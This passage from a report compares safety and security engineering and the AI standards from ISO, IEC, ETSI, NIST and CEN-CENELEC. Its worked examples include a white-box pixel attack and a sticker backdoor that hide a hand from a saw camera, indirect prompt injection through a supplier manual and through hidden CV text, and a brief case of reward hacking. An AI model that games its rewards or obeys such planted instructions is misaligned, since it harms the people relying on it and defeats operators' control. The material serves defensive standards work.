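A company therefore cannot simply add its security ratings to its accident figures. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about terrorism and natural disasters, which it said "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk". It was more hopeful about comparing ways to reduce both, such as investments that help a city recover from either. Safety and security teams could likewise compare remedies without a common unit of risk, but they would still have to decide how closely to work together.

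### Adding security to a safety case

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) start from the principle that "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They examine what this means for a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports claims about a system. They take a simplified case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump and check whether each claim still holds if somebody wants to cause harm.

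Many of the claims need more support. One claim in the original case is that the device a hospital receives is equivalent to the one testers examined. An honest supplier might have made a small undocumented change, but an attacker could swap the software during delivery. The case also relies on software tools to report faults, and someone could alter a tool to hide them. A claim that the device will stay safe has to allow for attackers becoming more capable over the years, which may shorten the time a hospital can use it. Bloomfield and colleagues add a claim about confidentiality, because stolen design documents can help an attacker.

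They conclude that a significant part of the safety case must address security explicitly, and that some designs will have to change substantially. A safety team told only that "the network is secure" could not make these changes. The example is a sketch, not a study of a real product, so it shows where a safety argument depends on security but not how many dangers a joint analysis would find.

### Starting from the loss: STPA-Sec

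William Young and Nancy Leveson go further in combining safety and security. Their STPA-Sec extends STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts first identify the losses that the owner will not accept, whatever the cause, and consider attackers only later.

Consider a mine vehicle that an operator drives by radio from above ground, like the one that Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues studied in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*. The analysis could go as follows:

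1. **Loss.** The vehicle kills a miner.
2. **Hazardous state.** It moves while somebody is in its path.
3. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who controls what: the operator commands the vehicle's controller, which commands the brakes, and a camera sends pictures back.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** They ask when a command could be dangerous because it is missing, wrong, late or too short. Here the brake command arrives two seconds late.
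5. **Causes.** The radio link may be overloaded, a programmer may have given video priority over commands, or an intruder may be delaying the messages.

Analysts can deal with all three causes in the last step with a single rule that the vehicle must stop if it receives no fresh command for half a second. They don't need to know how often intruders delay messages, but they still need to consider attackers, because an intruder who can forge fresh commands will keep the vehicle moving. The vehicle therefore also needs proof of who sent each command, which would be unnecessary if the only danger were an overloaded link.

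The method suits accidents in which every part works as designed, such as the Jeep whose brakes responded to forged messages. It is weaker at setting priorities. An analysis may produce hundreds of scenarios, and a company that cannot afford to prevent them all still has to judge which matter most. The team also needs somebody who knows how attackers work, or the last step will list only accidents. Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017), in *SAFE and Secure*, propose another hazard analysis that includes security from the start.

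### The case for separate analyses

Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo (2018) recommend separate safety and cyber-security assessments in *Risk assessment of machinery system with respect to safety and cyber-security*, a report for the Finnish research centre VTT. They see many similar steps in the two processes but few risks in common. If a machine's parts could fail in 300 ways and the machine faced 20 kinds of threat, a team that considered every pair would have 6,000 combinations to discuss, including unrelated ones such as hacking and a worn relay contact.

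A safety team can usually wait for a modification or an accident before repeating its assessment, while security specialists have to respond to newly published flaws. They also keep many of their findings confidential, but a machine's users need to know about its safety risks.

Malm and colleagues want the safety and security teams to coordinate. Any security problem that could affect safety goes into the safety assessment, and the safety team then validates the remedy. A firewall that drops unfamiliar messages, for example, might also drop a rarely used emergency stop command.

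*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-Assurance of Safety and Security* also favours separate safety and security work, with planned points when the teams exchange information. It argues that industry has not widely adopted any unified method because such methods oversimplify real projects. Low adoption is fair evidence of what companies find practical, but companies can also reject a good method because it would disrupt their departments. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, builds on the framework and notes that engineers have had little advice on how to structure a joint argument.

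Separate analyses are weakest where one team decides which findings to pass to the other. A security specialist may not realise that a two-second delay can kill somebody, and may record it as a minor fault in the video service. IEC TR 63069 divides the work in much the same way and has the same weakness. Companies can reduce it by having a safety engineer review all the security findings, which takes far less time than merging the analyses.

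### What case studies have found

Hänninen and colleagues tested a compromise on the mine vehicle. They first analysed its hazards under IEC 62061, a safety standard for machine controls. They then expanded the system description to include network connections, maintenance ports and people who might misuse the vehicle, and repeated the analysis. The second analysis revealed new hazards and new ways for known ones to occur.

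This supports the claim that a conventional safety analysis can miss dangers that attackers create. The paper does not count the added hazards, so it does not show how large the benefit is. The researchers also knew what they were looking for the second time, and they did not compare their approach with a separate security analysis or with STPA-Sec.

They then assigned safety integrity levels to the security hazards, so that the mine could rank everything on one scale and still comply with the safety standard. But the classification in IEC 62061 includes how often a hazardous event will occur and how probable it is, so anyone who uses it to classify an attack has to supply the probabilities that Cox and the National Research Council distrust. The team could avoid this by using the safety analysis to find the hazards and a security standard to grade the protection. Hänninen and colleagues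 allow for grading by a security standard, since they advise companies not to ignore those standards' own ratings.

Evidence for the framework with planned exchanges is also limited. In a doctoral thesis, Johnson reports a partial evaluation through case studies, which found "some utility" in mapping how the two fields relate and in identifying organisational gaps. The British government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) says that engineers had lacked worked examples of combining safety and human factors with secure design, and warns that unmanaged conflicts between them can add new ways for a system to fail.

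### Patches against certified software

Security teams want to install a patch before attackers can use the flaw it fixes, but safety teams want to leave approved software alone because any change can introduce a mistake and may mean repeating tests. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, write that cyber issues change "the traditional engineering tempo".

Suppose the networking software in a safety controller needs a security patch every 8 weeks, and testing and approving a new version takes 12. Each version will usually be out of date before the plant can install it. If the manufacturer groups patches into two releases a year, each patch waits on average 13 weeks for the next release and another 12 for approval. Attackers then have about 25 weeks to use a flaw that the manufacturer already knows how to fix.

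Installing each patch at once would close that gap but would mean relying on untested software for the shutdown. A better option is to move the networking software to a separate device that performs no safety function. If that device needs only a week of testing, the wait falls from 25 weeks to one. Malm and colleagues note that separate safety systems cost more because they need more components, but are easier to modify and protect. The engineers still have to show that a fault or an intruder in the networking device cannot interfere with the shutdown.

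When a flaw is in the safety controller itself, the plant can block the route to the flaw while testing continues, for example by disconnecting remote access. Disconnection may delay engineers who normally diagnose faults remotely, so the safety team should help decide how long it lasts.

### When a safe shutdown helps the attacker

Safety engineers usually design equipment to stop when something goes wrong, so an attacker who wants to halt production only has to make the equipment detect a problem. The two TRITON shutdowns protected the plant, but each stopped production for about a week.

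Stopping is dangerous in some places. Guidance from the University of York describes an attacker who falsely triggers an automated vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a junction. The brake would pass a safety test that checked only whether the vehicle stopped on command.

The arrangement of protective channels affects how many of them an attacker must control. If either of two channels can shut a plant down, an attacker needs to control only one to stop production but both to prevent a shutdown. If two out of three channels must agree, the attacker needs two for either purpose. The first arrangement suits a plant where a missed shutdown could kill people and an unnecessary one costs only money. The second may be better where a sudden stop is also dangerous. Neither arrangement helps much if the same method works on every channel.

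An attacker could also weaken the protection by causing repeated false shutdowns. Operators may bypass a system that keeps interrupting them, for the same reason that workers tape over the switch on a machine guard. The attacker would then have disabled the safety function without breaking into it. Analysts who consider only accidents might record the false shutdowns as a nuisance, while those who consider only intruders might overlook how operators respond.

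## International AI standards from ISO, IEC, ETSI and NIST

AI standards also treat accidents and attacks separately, partly because some of the same committees write them. IEC subcommittee 65A, which maintains IEC 61508, works with the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee on functional safety documents. The ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security wrote the new standard on attacks against AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090. ETSI and NIST have published security documents of their own.

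### AI in safety functions: TR 5469 and TS 22440

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The report starts from the two kinds of failure in IEC 61508, random hardware failures and systematic failures. Machine learning makes systematic failures harder to prevent. Programmers of ordinary safety software work from a specification, and reviewers can check the program against it. With machine learning, the training data largely replace the specification. If the pictures used to train a saw's hand-detecting camera include no blue gloves, the camera may miss a hand in a blue glove even though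 the code has no errors.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and when the report came out, nobody knew of a set of methods sufficient for Class III. A separate scale describes how the AI is used, from A1, where it can make automated decisions in a safety system, to D, where it is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. The saw's camera would be at A1, and its neural network probably in Class II or III. The report sets no limit on how often such a camera may miss a hand.

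It also describes problems that involve neither a broken part nor an attacker. Conditions can drift from the training data, for instance when a factory replaces a sensor. In "reward hacking", an AI system finds a way to score well without doing its job properly. The report's example is a camera system that earns rewards for detecting people, so it follows the same people and misses events elsewhere. One remedy the report suggests is an independent system that checks whether the rewards were deserved.

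Clause 8.5 deals with attackers. Some malicious inputs break the software that runs the model, for example by overflowing a buffer. For these, the report refers to existing security standards, including IEC 62443. Other inputs make the model compute the wrong answer even though the software runs correctly. For example, stickers on a glove might stop the camera from recognising a hand. According to the report, existing standards are insufficient against such inputs. The report also mentions attackers who insert malicious data during training.

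According to the report, inputs that fool one model generally also fool models with different architectures. This weakens one of the better defences against common-cause failure, which is to use components with different designs. Two cameras with separately designed neural networks might still miss the same altered glove, and the report cites research in which combining varied models did not harden a system enough.

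The report also states that the properties that make a system resilient to attack are "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety, but gives no example at that point. Randomly resizing each image, one of the defences it describes, may be one. This makes an attack harder to prepare, but it can also make the camera respond differently to the same picture, and safety engineers want behaviour they can repeat in a test.

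Developers should analyse who might attack and who might get hurt. In some cases they may omit protection if attackers could hurt only themselves. A developer could read this as permission to ignore an operator who fools a safety camera to keep a saw running, since that operator may endanger nobody else. ISO's draft standard for machines, however, would require the designer to consider the operator's incentive to do so.

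A note in TR 5469 limits all this advice to keeping equipment safe despite an AI-specific security threat. The advice does not cover controlling the malicious act itself.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, will have three parts. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 1's scope does not mention attackers. Part 2 will give guidance. According to ISO/IEC's scope, reproduced by BSI, Part 3 will give examples and include "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In August, BSI still listed TR 5469 as current.

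### Why a test with random noise cannot replace a test with an attacker

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep performing when their inputs change. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which use mathematical proofs. A statistical test samples possible changes to an input, while a proof covers every change up to a chosen size.

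A simple classifier shows how much the two results can differ. The saw's camera takes a greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels (100 × 100). The classifier adds the brightness of some pixels, subtracts the brightness of the others and reports a hand if the total is above zero. One picture of a hand scores 233.

Random noise moves each pixel up or down by one brightness level out of 256. Most of these changes cancel out, so the score typically shifts by only √10,000, or 100. The classifier misses the hand only if the noise lowers the score by at least 2.33 times that amount, which happens in about 1% of noisy copies of this picture.

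An attacker who knows which pixels the classifier adds and which it subtracts can make every change lower the score. Changing every pixel by one level would lower it by 10,000, but the attacker needs to change only 234 pixels, about 2% of the picture. If the pictures of hands score between 233 and 9,000, the classifier recognises at least 99% of noisy copies, but the attacker can defeat it on every picture.

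More testing with random noise would not reveal the problem. The hand in a picture that scores 1,000 would still be detected in billions of noisy trials, but the attacker could hide it by changing 1,001 pixels. The difference is greater in larger pictures, because the effect of noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number.

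Real neural networks are more complicated, but small, carefully directed changes fool them too. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading image classifiers against several kinds of alteration and found that their accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst kind than on average. Tests that include attacks can also be too easy. Talluri cites a study by Croce and Hein that retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks and found lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

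With a proof, an engineer does not have to guess how clever the attacker will be. For the picture that scores 233, the engineer can prove that no change smaller than 0.0233 (233 ÷ 10,000) of a brightness level per pixel will hide the hand. This holds whether the change is accidental or deliberate, but it does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Proofs about real networks also depend on complex software, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

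Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 lets the developer choose how large a change to the input the proof should cover. The series sets no minimum that every network must withstand, and its methods specify the disturbance to the input, not the resources of anyone who might cause it.

### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection in NIST's taxonomy

Developers can find a description of the attacker in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's report AI 100-2 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

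The attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results or extract private information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses. It lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI, including changing training data, changing the model and sending it queries. One of the six is a restriction that applies in some poisoning attacks, where the attacker can insert pictures but not choose their labels.

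| Attack | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control over an input to the finished model | A patterned glove hides a hand from the saw's camera |
| Data poisoning | Control over some training data | A contractor labels pictures of hands as wood |
| Backdoor poisoning | Usually control over training data and later inputs | The camera ignores any hand next to a yellow sticker |
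| Indirect prompt injection | A way to place text where the system will read it | A supplier's manual contains hidden instructions for an AI assistant |
| Model extraction | Permission to send queries | A competitor reconstructs the model from its answers |

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, but recommend white-box analysis to test a system against the worst case. The attacker who hid the hand by changing 234 pixels had white-box knowledge.

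Good accuracy figures offer little reassurance against backdoor poisoning. If a training set of a million pictures contains 10,000 random labelling mistakes, the model may still learn to recognise hands well, because most of its examples are right. Now suppose an attacker adds just 100 pictures of hands beside a yellow sticker, all labelled as wood. If those are enough to teach the model that a hand beside the sticker is wood, it will still perform as well as before on 10,000 ordinary test pictures, because none of them contains the sticker. The attacker can then put a sticker on the saw so that the model mistakes a hand beside it for wood.

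Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. It would cover a contractor who mislabels 100 pictures to do harm, but not one who mislabels them because he is tired. A developer who finds the wrong labels may therefore not know which document applies until someone establishes the contractor's motive.

The taxonomy provides terms for describing a threat model but does not specify which attackers a particular product must withstand or how much risk is acceptable. Following it is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues warn that many defences have only been tested in practice, because the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs like those in modern cryptography. A defence that works against today's attacks may therefore fail against a new one, and NIST intends to keep updating the report.

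### ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on deliberate attacks

ISO and IEC published 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work. It is meant to help organisations of any size that develop or use AI understand the consequences of AI-specific threats and learn how to detect and reduce those threats.

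The standard is for sale, but the specialist website ISO27001security describes it in *ISO/IEC 27090*. According to that description, the standard covers at least a dozen types of attack, including poisoning, evasion, prompt injection and model theft. Others try to discover what was in the training data, for example whether a hospital used a particular patient's scan. The standard spends about a page on each attack, explaining what it is, what it could do and how to detect and reduce it. An annex links the attacks to stages in the system's life and to the assets they affect.

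ISO27001security says the standard assumes a motivated and capable attacker, and criticises it for largely disregarding design flaws, software bugs and power problems. It also finds little in the standard about insiders in the organisations that develop and use AI. NIST's taxonomy classifies attackers by what they can control, so it needs no separate category for insiders to describe an employee who alters training data. Under either document, an organisation would still need rules such as separation of duties to limit what that employee can do.

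The scope became narrower during drafting. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), an earlier draft, offered guidance on "security threats and failures", while the published scope refers to "security threats and compromises". The new wording suits a security standard better, but a company has to look elsewhere for help with accidental failures. The published scope offers information and does not mention any level of resistance that an AI system must reach.

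### What ETSI requires over a system's life

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) goes further by setting requirements. ETSI adopted it as a European standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. It has 13 principles and assigns duties to developers, to the organisations that operate AI systems and to those that control the data. It is not intended for research systems that nobody will deploy.

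The main requirements follow the life of a system:

- In design, developers and operators must analyse threats, manage security risks and give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems.
- In development, they must list and protect their assets, keep development separate from other activities and assess outside components. Developers must record where public training data came from and test the system's security before release.
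- In deployment, operators must tell users about the system's limits, possible failures and security updates.
- In maintenance, developers must provide patches where possible, and operators must record what the system and its users do.
- At the end of the system's life, they must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

Some of the more specific provisions are only recommendations. A threat model "should" cover AI-specific attacks such as poisoning and attempts to recover training data, and operators should likewise analyse their records for signs of poisoning or gradual drift. The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but the clause on threat modelling does not list it among its examples. A thorough developer would include it anyway, since the clause gives only examples.

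Because developers usually discover poisoning after training, if at all, ETSI says they should record the web address of each page they copy for training data and when they copied it. If somebody later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether the model was trained on it. The record does not prevent poisoning, but without it a developer might have to retrain the model because it could not rule out an attack.

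Other requirements do not specify how strong a control must be. Developers that let outside customers query a model must apply controls, such as rate limits, against attacks made through those queries. If copying a model takes a million queries, a limit of 1,000 a day per account would delay an attacker with one account by nearly three years, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish in a day. ETSI does not specify how long the delay must be or how many accounts to assume. Operators choose their controls based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk.

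One requirement covers both safety and security. Developers and operators must design AI systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". A company that followed it would have to consider both the patterned glove and the blue glove missing from the training pictures. But the requirement gives no error rate and no method for combining the safety and security analyses. ETSI's specification on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The European standards drafted for the AI Act are separate documents.

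### Management standards leave the threat model to the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation has to assess AI risks, decide how to treat them and review whether its arrangements work. ISO/IEC 23894, published earlier that year, gives guidance on AI risk management, adapted from the general risk management standard, ISO 31000.

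ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is much broader than the definition in IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, where risk combines the probability and severity of physical harm. TR 5469 quotes both definitions but uses only the one from IEC 61508. Under the broader definition, a stolen model, a biased decision and a crushed hand can all appear in the same risk register. This helps managers notice threats that belong to different departments, but not decide how much to spend on each.

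ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 both include security among the objectives an organisation may need to consider, and 23894 lists data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model theft as AI-specific concerns. Neither requires every organisation to assume a particular kind of attacker. Certification to 42001 covers a company's management system, so two certified companies could both make hand-detecting cameras, with one testing them against white-box attackers and the other only against random noise.

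### Where the safety and security documents meet

The documents give a developer quite different starting points for an attack on the saw's camera.

| Document | Status in 2026 | Attacker | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Technical report from 2024 | Somebody who crafts inputs or poisons training data | None |
| TS 22440 | Part 3 reached committee draft by April | General considerations on security threats in Part 3 | Not settled |
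| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published in 2021 and 2023 | No particular attacker | None; the developer chooses the size of change |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary report, 2025 edition | Classified by goal, capability and knowledge | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published in October | Mainly a deliberate outsider | No threshold in its scope |
| EN 304 223 | European standard since December 2025 | Types of attack, but no particular attacker | Requirements without numerical thresholds |
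| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | For the organisation to decide | For the management system only |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance from 2023 | For the organisation to decide | None |

A company can use these documents together. The security team could use NIST's taxonomy to describe an attacker with a patterned glove, and a formal method from ISO/IEC 24029 to test the effect of small changes to the picture. The safety team could use TR 5469 to add a separate protective function, such as a light curtain that stops the blade when anything crosses it. Unlike a second neural network, a light curtain does not have to recognise a hand, so the pattern on the glove would not affect it.

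The guidance lacks a step between a successful attack in the laboratory and a decision about the safety function. If testers fool the camera with 30 of 100 gloves, the 30% depends on how they designed the gloves, so the safety team cannot use it as a probability of failure on demand. TR 5469 tells developers to evaluate how attacks would affect functional safety before choosing countermeasures, but it gives no rule for turning the result into a safety integrity level. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves a similar gap for cars because its list of causes omits attacks. Until TS 22440 or another document supplies a rule, it is safer to assume that an attacker can defeat the camera and not rely on it for protection against that attacker.

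### NIST's work on AI agents

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy devotes less than a page to the security of agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as browsing the web or running commands. An agent can do more damage than a classifier because it may hold passwords and permissions. For example, an AI maintenance assistant might read suppliers' manuals and update settings in a factory's control system. If a manual contains an attacker's hidden instruction to raise a speed limit, the assistant may carry it out using its legitimate access.

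In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers for information on how to secure AI agents. The request covered poisoned models and instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. It also covered uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objectives, which AI 100-2 leaves out when no attacker is involved. The center announced a broader initiative on agent standards in February.

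NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence also published a concept paper that month on agents' identities and permissions. If the maintenance assistant has its own identity, the factory can let it read settings but not change them, and can tell its actions apart from those of the engineer who started it. Nuclear plants use the same kind of graded access for employees. Read-only access would stop the hidden instruction from changing the speed limit directly, but the assistant could still recommend the change to an engineer who has permission to make it.

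## The European standards drafted for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A company gains no such presumption by following the AI documents from ISO, IEC, ETSI or NIST.

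Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants. To train it, the developer paid a contractor to grade 200,000 old CVs. The contractor added an invented certificate to 400 of them, gave those 400 top marks, and then sold job seekers the tip to list that certificate. An employer using the software receives 1,000 applications for a job and interviews 50 people. Twenty of the applicants have bought the tip, and the software puts them all at the top, so they all get interviews. Normally only about one of them would have, so about 19 other people lose their interviews.

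### Errors and intruders in Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Under Article 15(4), a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, including those that arise through its contact with people and other systems. Developers can, for example, use redundancy and backup plans to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the developer must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns next.

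Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires a system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks, all of which NIST's taxonomy also covers. The same duty applies to model poisoning, which manipulates a ready-made component used in training, and to model flaws, which the Act does not define and which need not involve an attacker.

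The contractor's false grades fall under Article 15(5). If a fault in the contractor's software had instead given top marks to every CV in a certain typeface, Article 15(4) would apply, along with the Act's rules on training data, because no third party would have attempted an attack. The developer would see much the same symptom in both cases. Redundancy would not help much in either, because a second model trained on the same grades would learn the same mistake.

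An attack can also start a feedback loop, the kind of problem that Article 15(4) covers. If employers hire some of the people who bought the tip, and the developer trains the next version on those hires, the certificate will appear to predict success. The loop can continue after the contractor has stopped grading CVs.

### Separate standards and a duty to make them coherent

The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (C(2025) 3871) keeps the Act's division between errors and attacks. In it, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. The robustness standard must cover everything in Article 15(4), and the cybersecurity standard everything in Article 15(5). For cybersecurity, the drafters must also take account of the requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act.

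The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to "ensure coherence" among the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to make all ten subjects part of one system. The standards must share terms and, as far as possible, show how the Act's requirements depend on one another. The Commission does not ask for a joint analysis of errors and attacks. The standards could therefore use consistent terms and still leave a developer unsure which one applies to a batch of wrong grades.

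Two of the request's definitions suit accidents better than attacks. The request defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but there are no failure rates for estimating how likely a contractor is to be dishonest. It also asks that the standards reflect the "state of the art", meaning accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. This spares companies from having to use unproven defences. But attackers can use an experimental method as soon as they learn about it, so a defence that meets the standard may already be out of date.

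The June 2025 request replaced one from 2023, partly because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. The Commission set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after it adopted the request, and the two bodies missed that deadline as well.

### From weaknesses to measures in prEN 18282

The cybersecurity draft is called prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a proposed European standard. DIN published an English version in Germany on 15 May 2026. The public preview contains the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions, but it stops before the requirements. Their content is therefore public only through the headings in the table of contents, which set out this sequence:

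1. **Circumstances.** The developer describes how and where people will use the system and identifies what needs protection. For the hiring software, this includes the grades, the trained model and the CVs it will read. A binding annex covers assets specific to AI.
2. **Vulnerabilities.** The developer looks for weaknesses. It has accepted all the grades from one contractor without a second opinion.
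3. **Threats.** It considers what could exploit them. Somebody at the contractor could sell false grades.
4. **Risks.** It determines which risks are relevant and which it can accept.
5. **Measures.** It chooses protections and puts them in place.

Further clauses cover testing and documentation. Because the clauses on vulnerabilities come before those on threats, a developer could notice the unchecked grades without first imagining a dishonest contractor. The clauses also refer back to one another, so a newly discovered threat can prompt a search for more weaknesses.

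For data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, the draft has separate headings for each of the five steps in Article 15(5). The measures under those headings are not public, but a developer could deal with the false grades like this:

| Step | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Have a second company grade some of the same CVs |
| Detect | Search for single phrases that raise an applicant's rank unusually far |
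| Respond | Return to an earlier version of the model |
| Resolve | Remove the contractor's grades and retrain |
| Control | Limit how far one line of a CV can move an applicant |

The preview does define "control" as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. Such a measure is useful against poisoning because the other steps can fail. Suppose the second company grades 500 CVs chosen at random. On average, the sample will include one of the 400 altered CVs (500 × 0.002), and there is a 37% chance that it will include none. If honest graders disagree about 3% of CVs, the sample will also contain about 15 ordinary disagreements, so one more caused by an altered CV will not stand out. A limit on the effect of any single line would reduce the harm even if the developer never found the certificate.

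The draft has a single heading for generative AI, with no separate steps, and the clause is about a page long at most. The draft does define prompt injection, which an applicant could attempt by writing "rank me first" in white text on the white background of a CV.

Ordinary IT security is outside the scope of prEN 18282. If an attacker reached the grades through an unsecured server, the developer would need other standards to secure the server and prEN 18282 to deal with the poisoned model. Unlike American medical device standards, the draft does not create a separate risk management system for security. The developer can include the security results in its general risk process for the AI system.

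### What the testers assume about the attacker

The testing clause has headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team tests, in which people try to break the system. One heading under adversarial testing is "Attacker knowledge assumptions". NIST also distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks by how much the attacker knows.

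The assumption about an attacker's access can decide the test's result. Suppose there are 50,000 plausible names for a certificate, and black-box testers have time to try 1,000. They have a 2% chance of finding the one the contractor invented. Testers who can see the training data could list the phrases that appear mostly in top-marked CVs and might find it in an afternoon. The people who bought the tip need no technical knowledge, because the contractor has told them what to write. If the draft lets developers assume a black-box attacker, the hiring software could easily pass the test and still contain the trick.

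According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to set numerical limits for every kind of attack and every use of AI. Developers will probably have to choose at least some limits themselves.

The introduction also allows a developer to use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, and to justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a young field, where a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date. But two developers could then follow the same standard and reach very different levels of protection, as car makers can when they rate the feasibility of an attack.

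### Whether a dishonest applicant is an attacker

The draft's introduction calls attackers "unauthorized third parties", much as Article 15(5) does. Its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems, which DIN and other national bodies circulated with the draft, calls them "malicious third parties". The drafters took that phrase from recital 76, in the AI Act's explanatory introduction.

An applicant who lists the invented certificate is lying to get an interview but may not wish anyone harm, like the factory worker who tapes over a switch to get the job done. The word "unauthorised" covers this applicant, because nobody has authorised applicants to change their own ranking by deception, but "malicious" may not. A developer should follow the wider wording, "unauthorised", because it appears in the Act's articles, which are binding, while the recitals only help to interpret them.

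The words "third parties" make it unclear whether the draft covers attacks by the developer's own employees. The contractor is a third party and had permission to grade CVs, though not to grade them falsely. An employee who did the same thing would not ordinarily be called a third party. But the draft also borrows the definition of an attack from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary standard for information security. That definition covers attempts to alter an asset or use it without authorisation, whoever makes them. It would include the employee, and so would the draft's definition of data poisoning, which refers only to "the attacker".

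The committee could settle this by stating that the definition of cybersecurity covers attacks by insiders. Until it does, a developer that defends mainly against outsiders could argue that it has followed the definition, even though the people who prepare its training data have the best opportunity to poison it.

### Probability and misuse in prEN 18228

The developer would use its security findings in the risk management process in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228. The draft is based on the principles of product safety and covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Like ISO 14971 for medical devices, it requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable levels.

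It defines risk by probability and severity, as the Commission's request does. The developer can estimate how severe the false grades would be. If 20 buyers of the tip apply for each of 500 jobs, other applicants lose about 9,500 interviews (19 × 500). The developer can also measure honest grading mistakes by having a second person grade the same CVs. But neither method shows how likely a contractor is to cheat.

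The cybersecurity draft also has this problem. It defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the probability of the incident, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. The car standard and the FDA replaced the probability of an attack with ratings of how easy the attack would be, but the European drafts use probability, at least in their definitions. The cybersecurity draft defines "probability" separately, and that definition might allow a looser meaning than frequency, but the public preview ends one entry before it.

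The two drafts also cover harm to different parties. A note in prEN 18282 associates cybersecurity risk with harm to an organisation, whereas prEN 18228 covers harm to people and explicitly excludes managing the risks that organisations face. A security team might therefore rate the false grades as minor because the developer loses no money, even though 9,500 people miss interviews. Before the security result enters the risk process, somebody has to express it as harm to applicants. Instructions for doing this would belong under the cybersecurity draft's heading on linking its results to the system's other risk controls.

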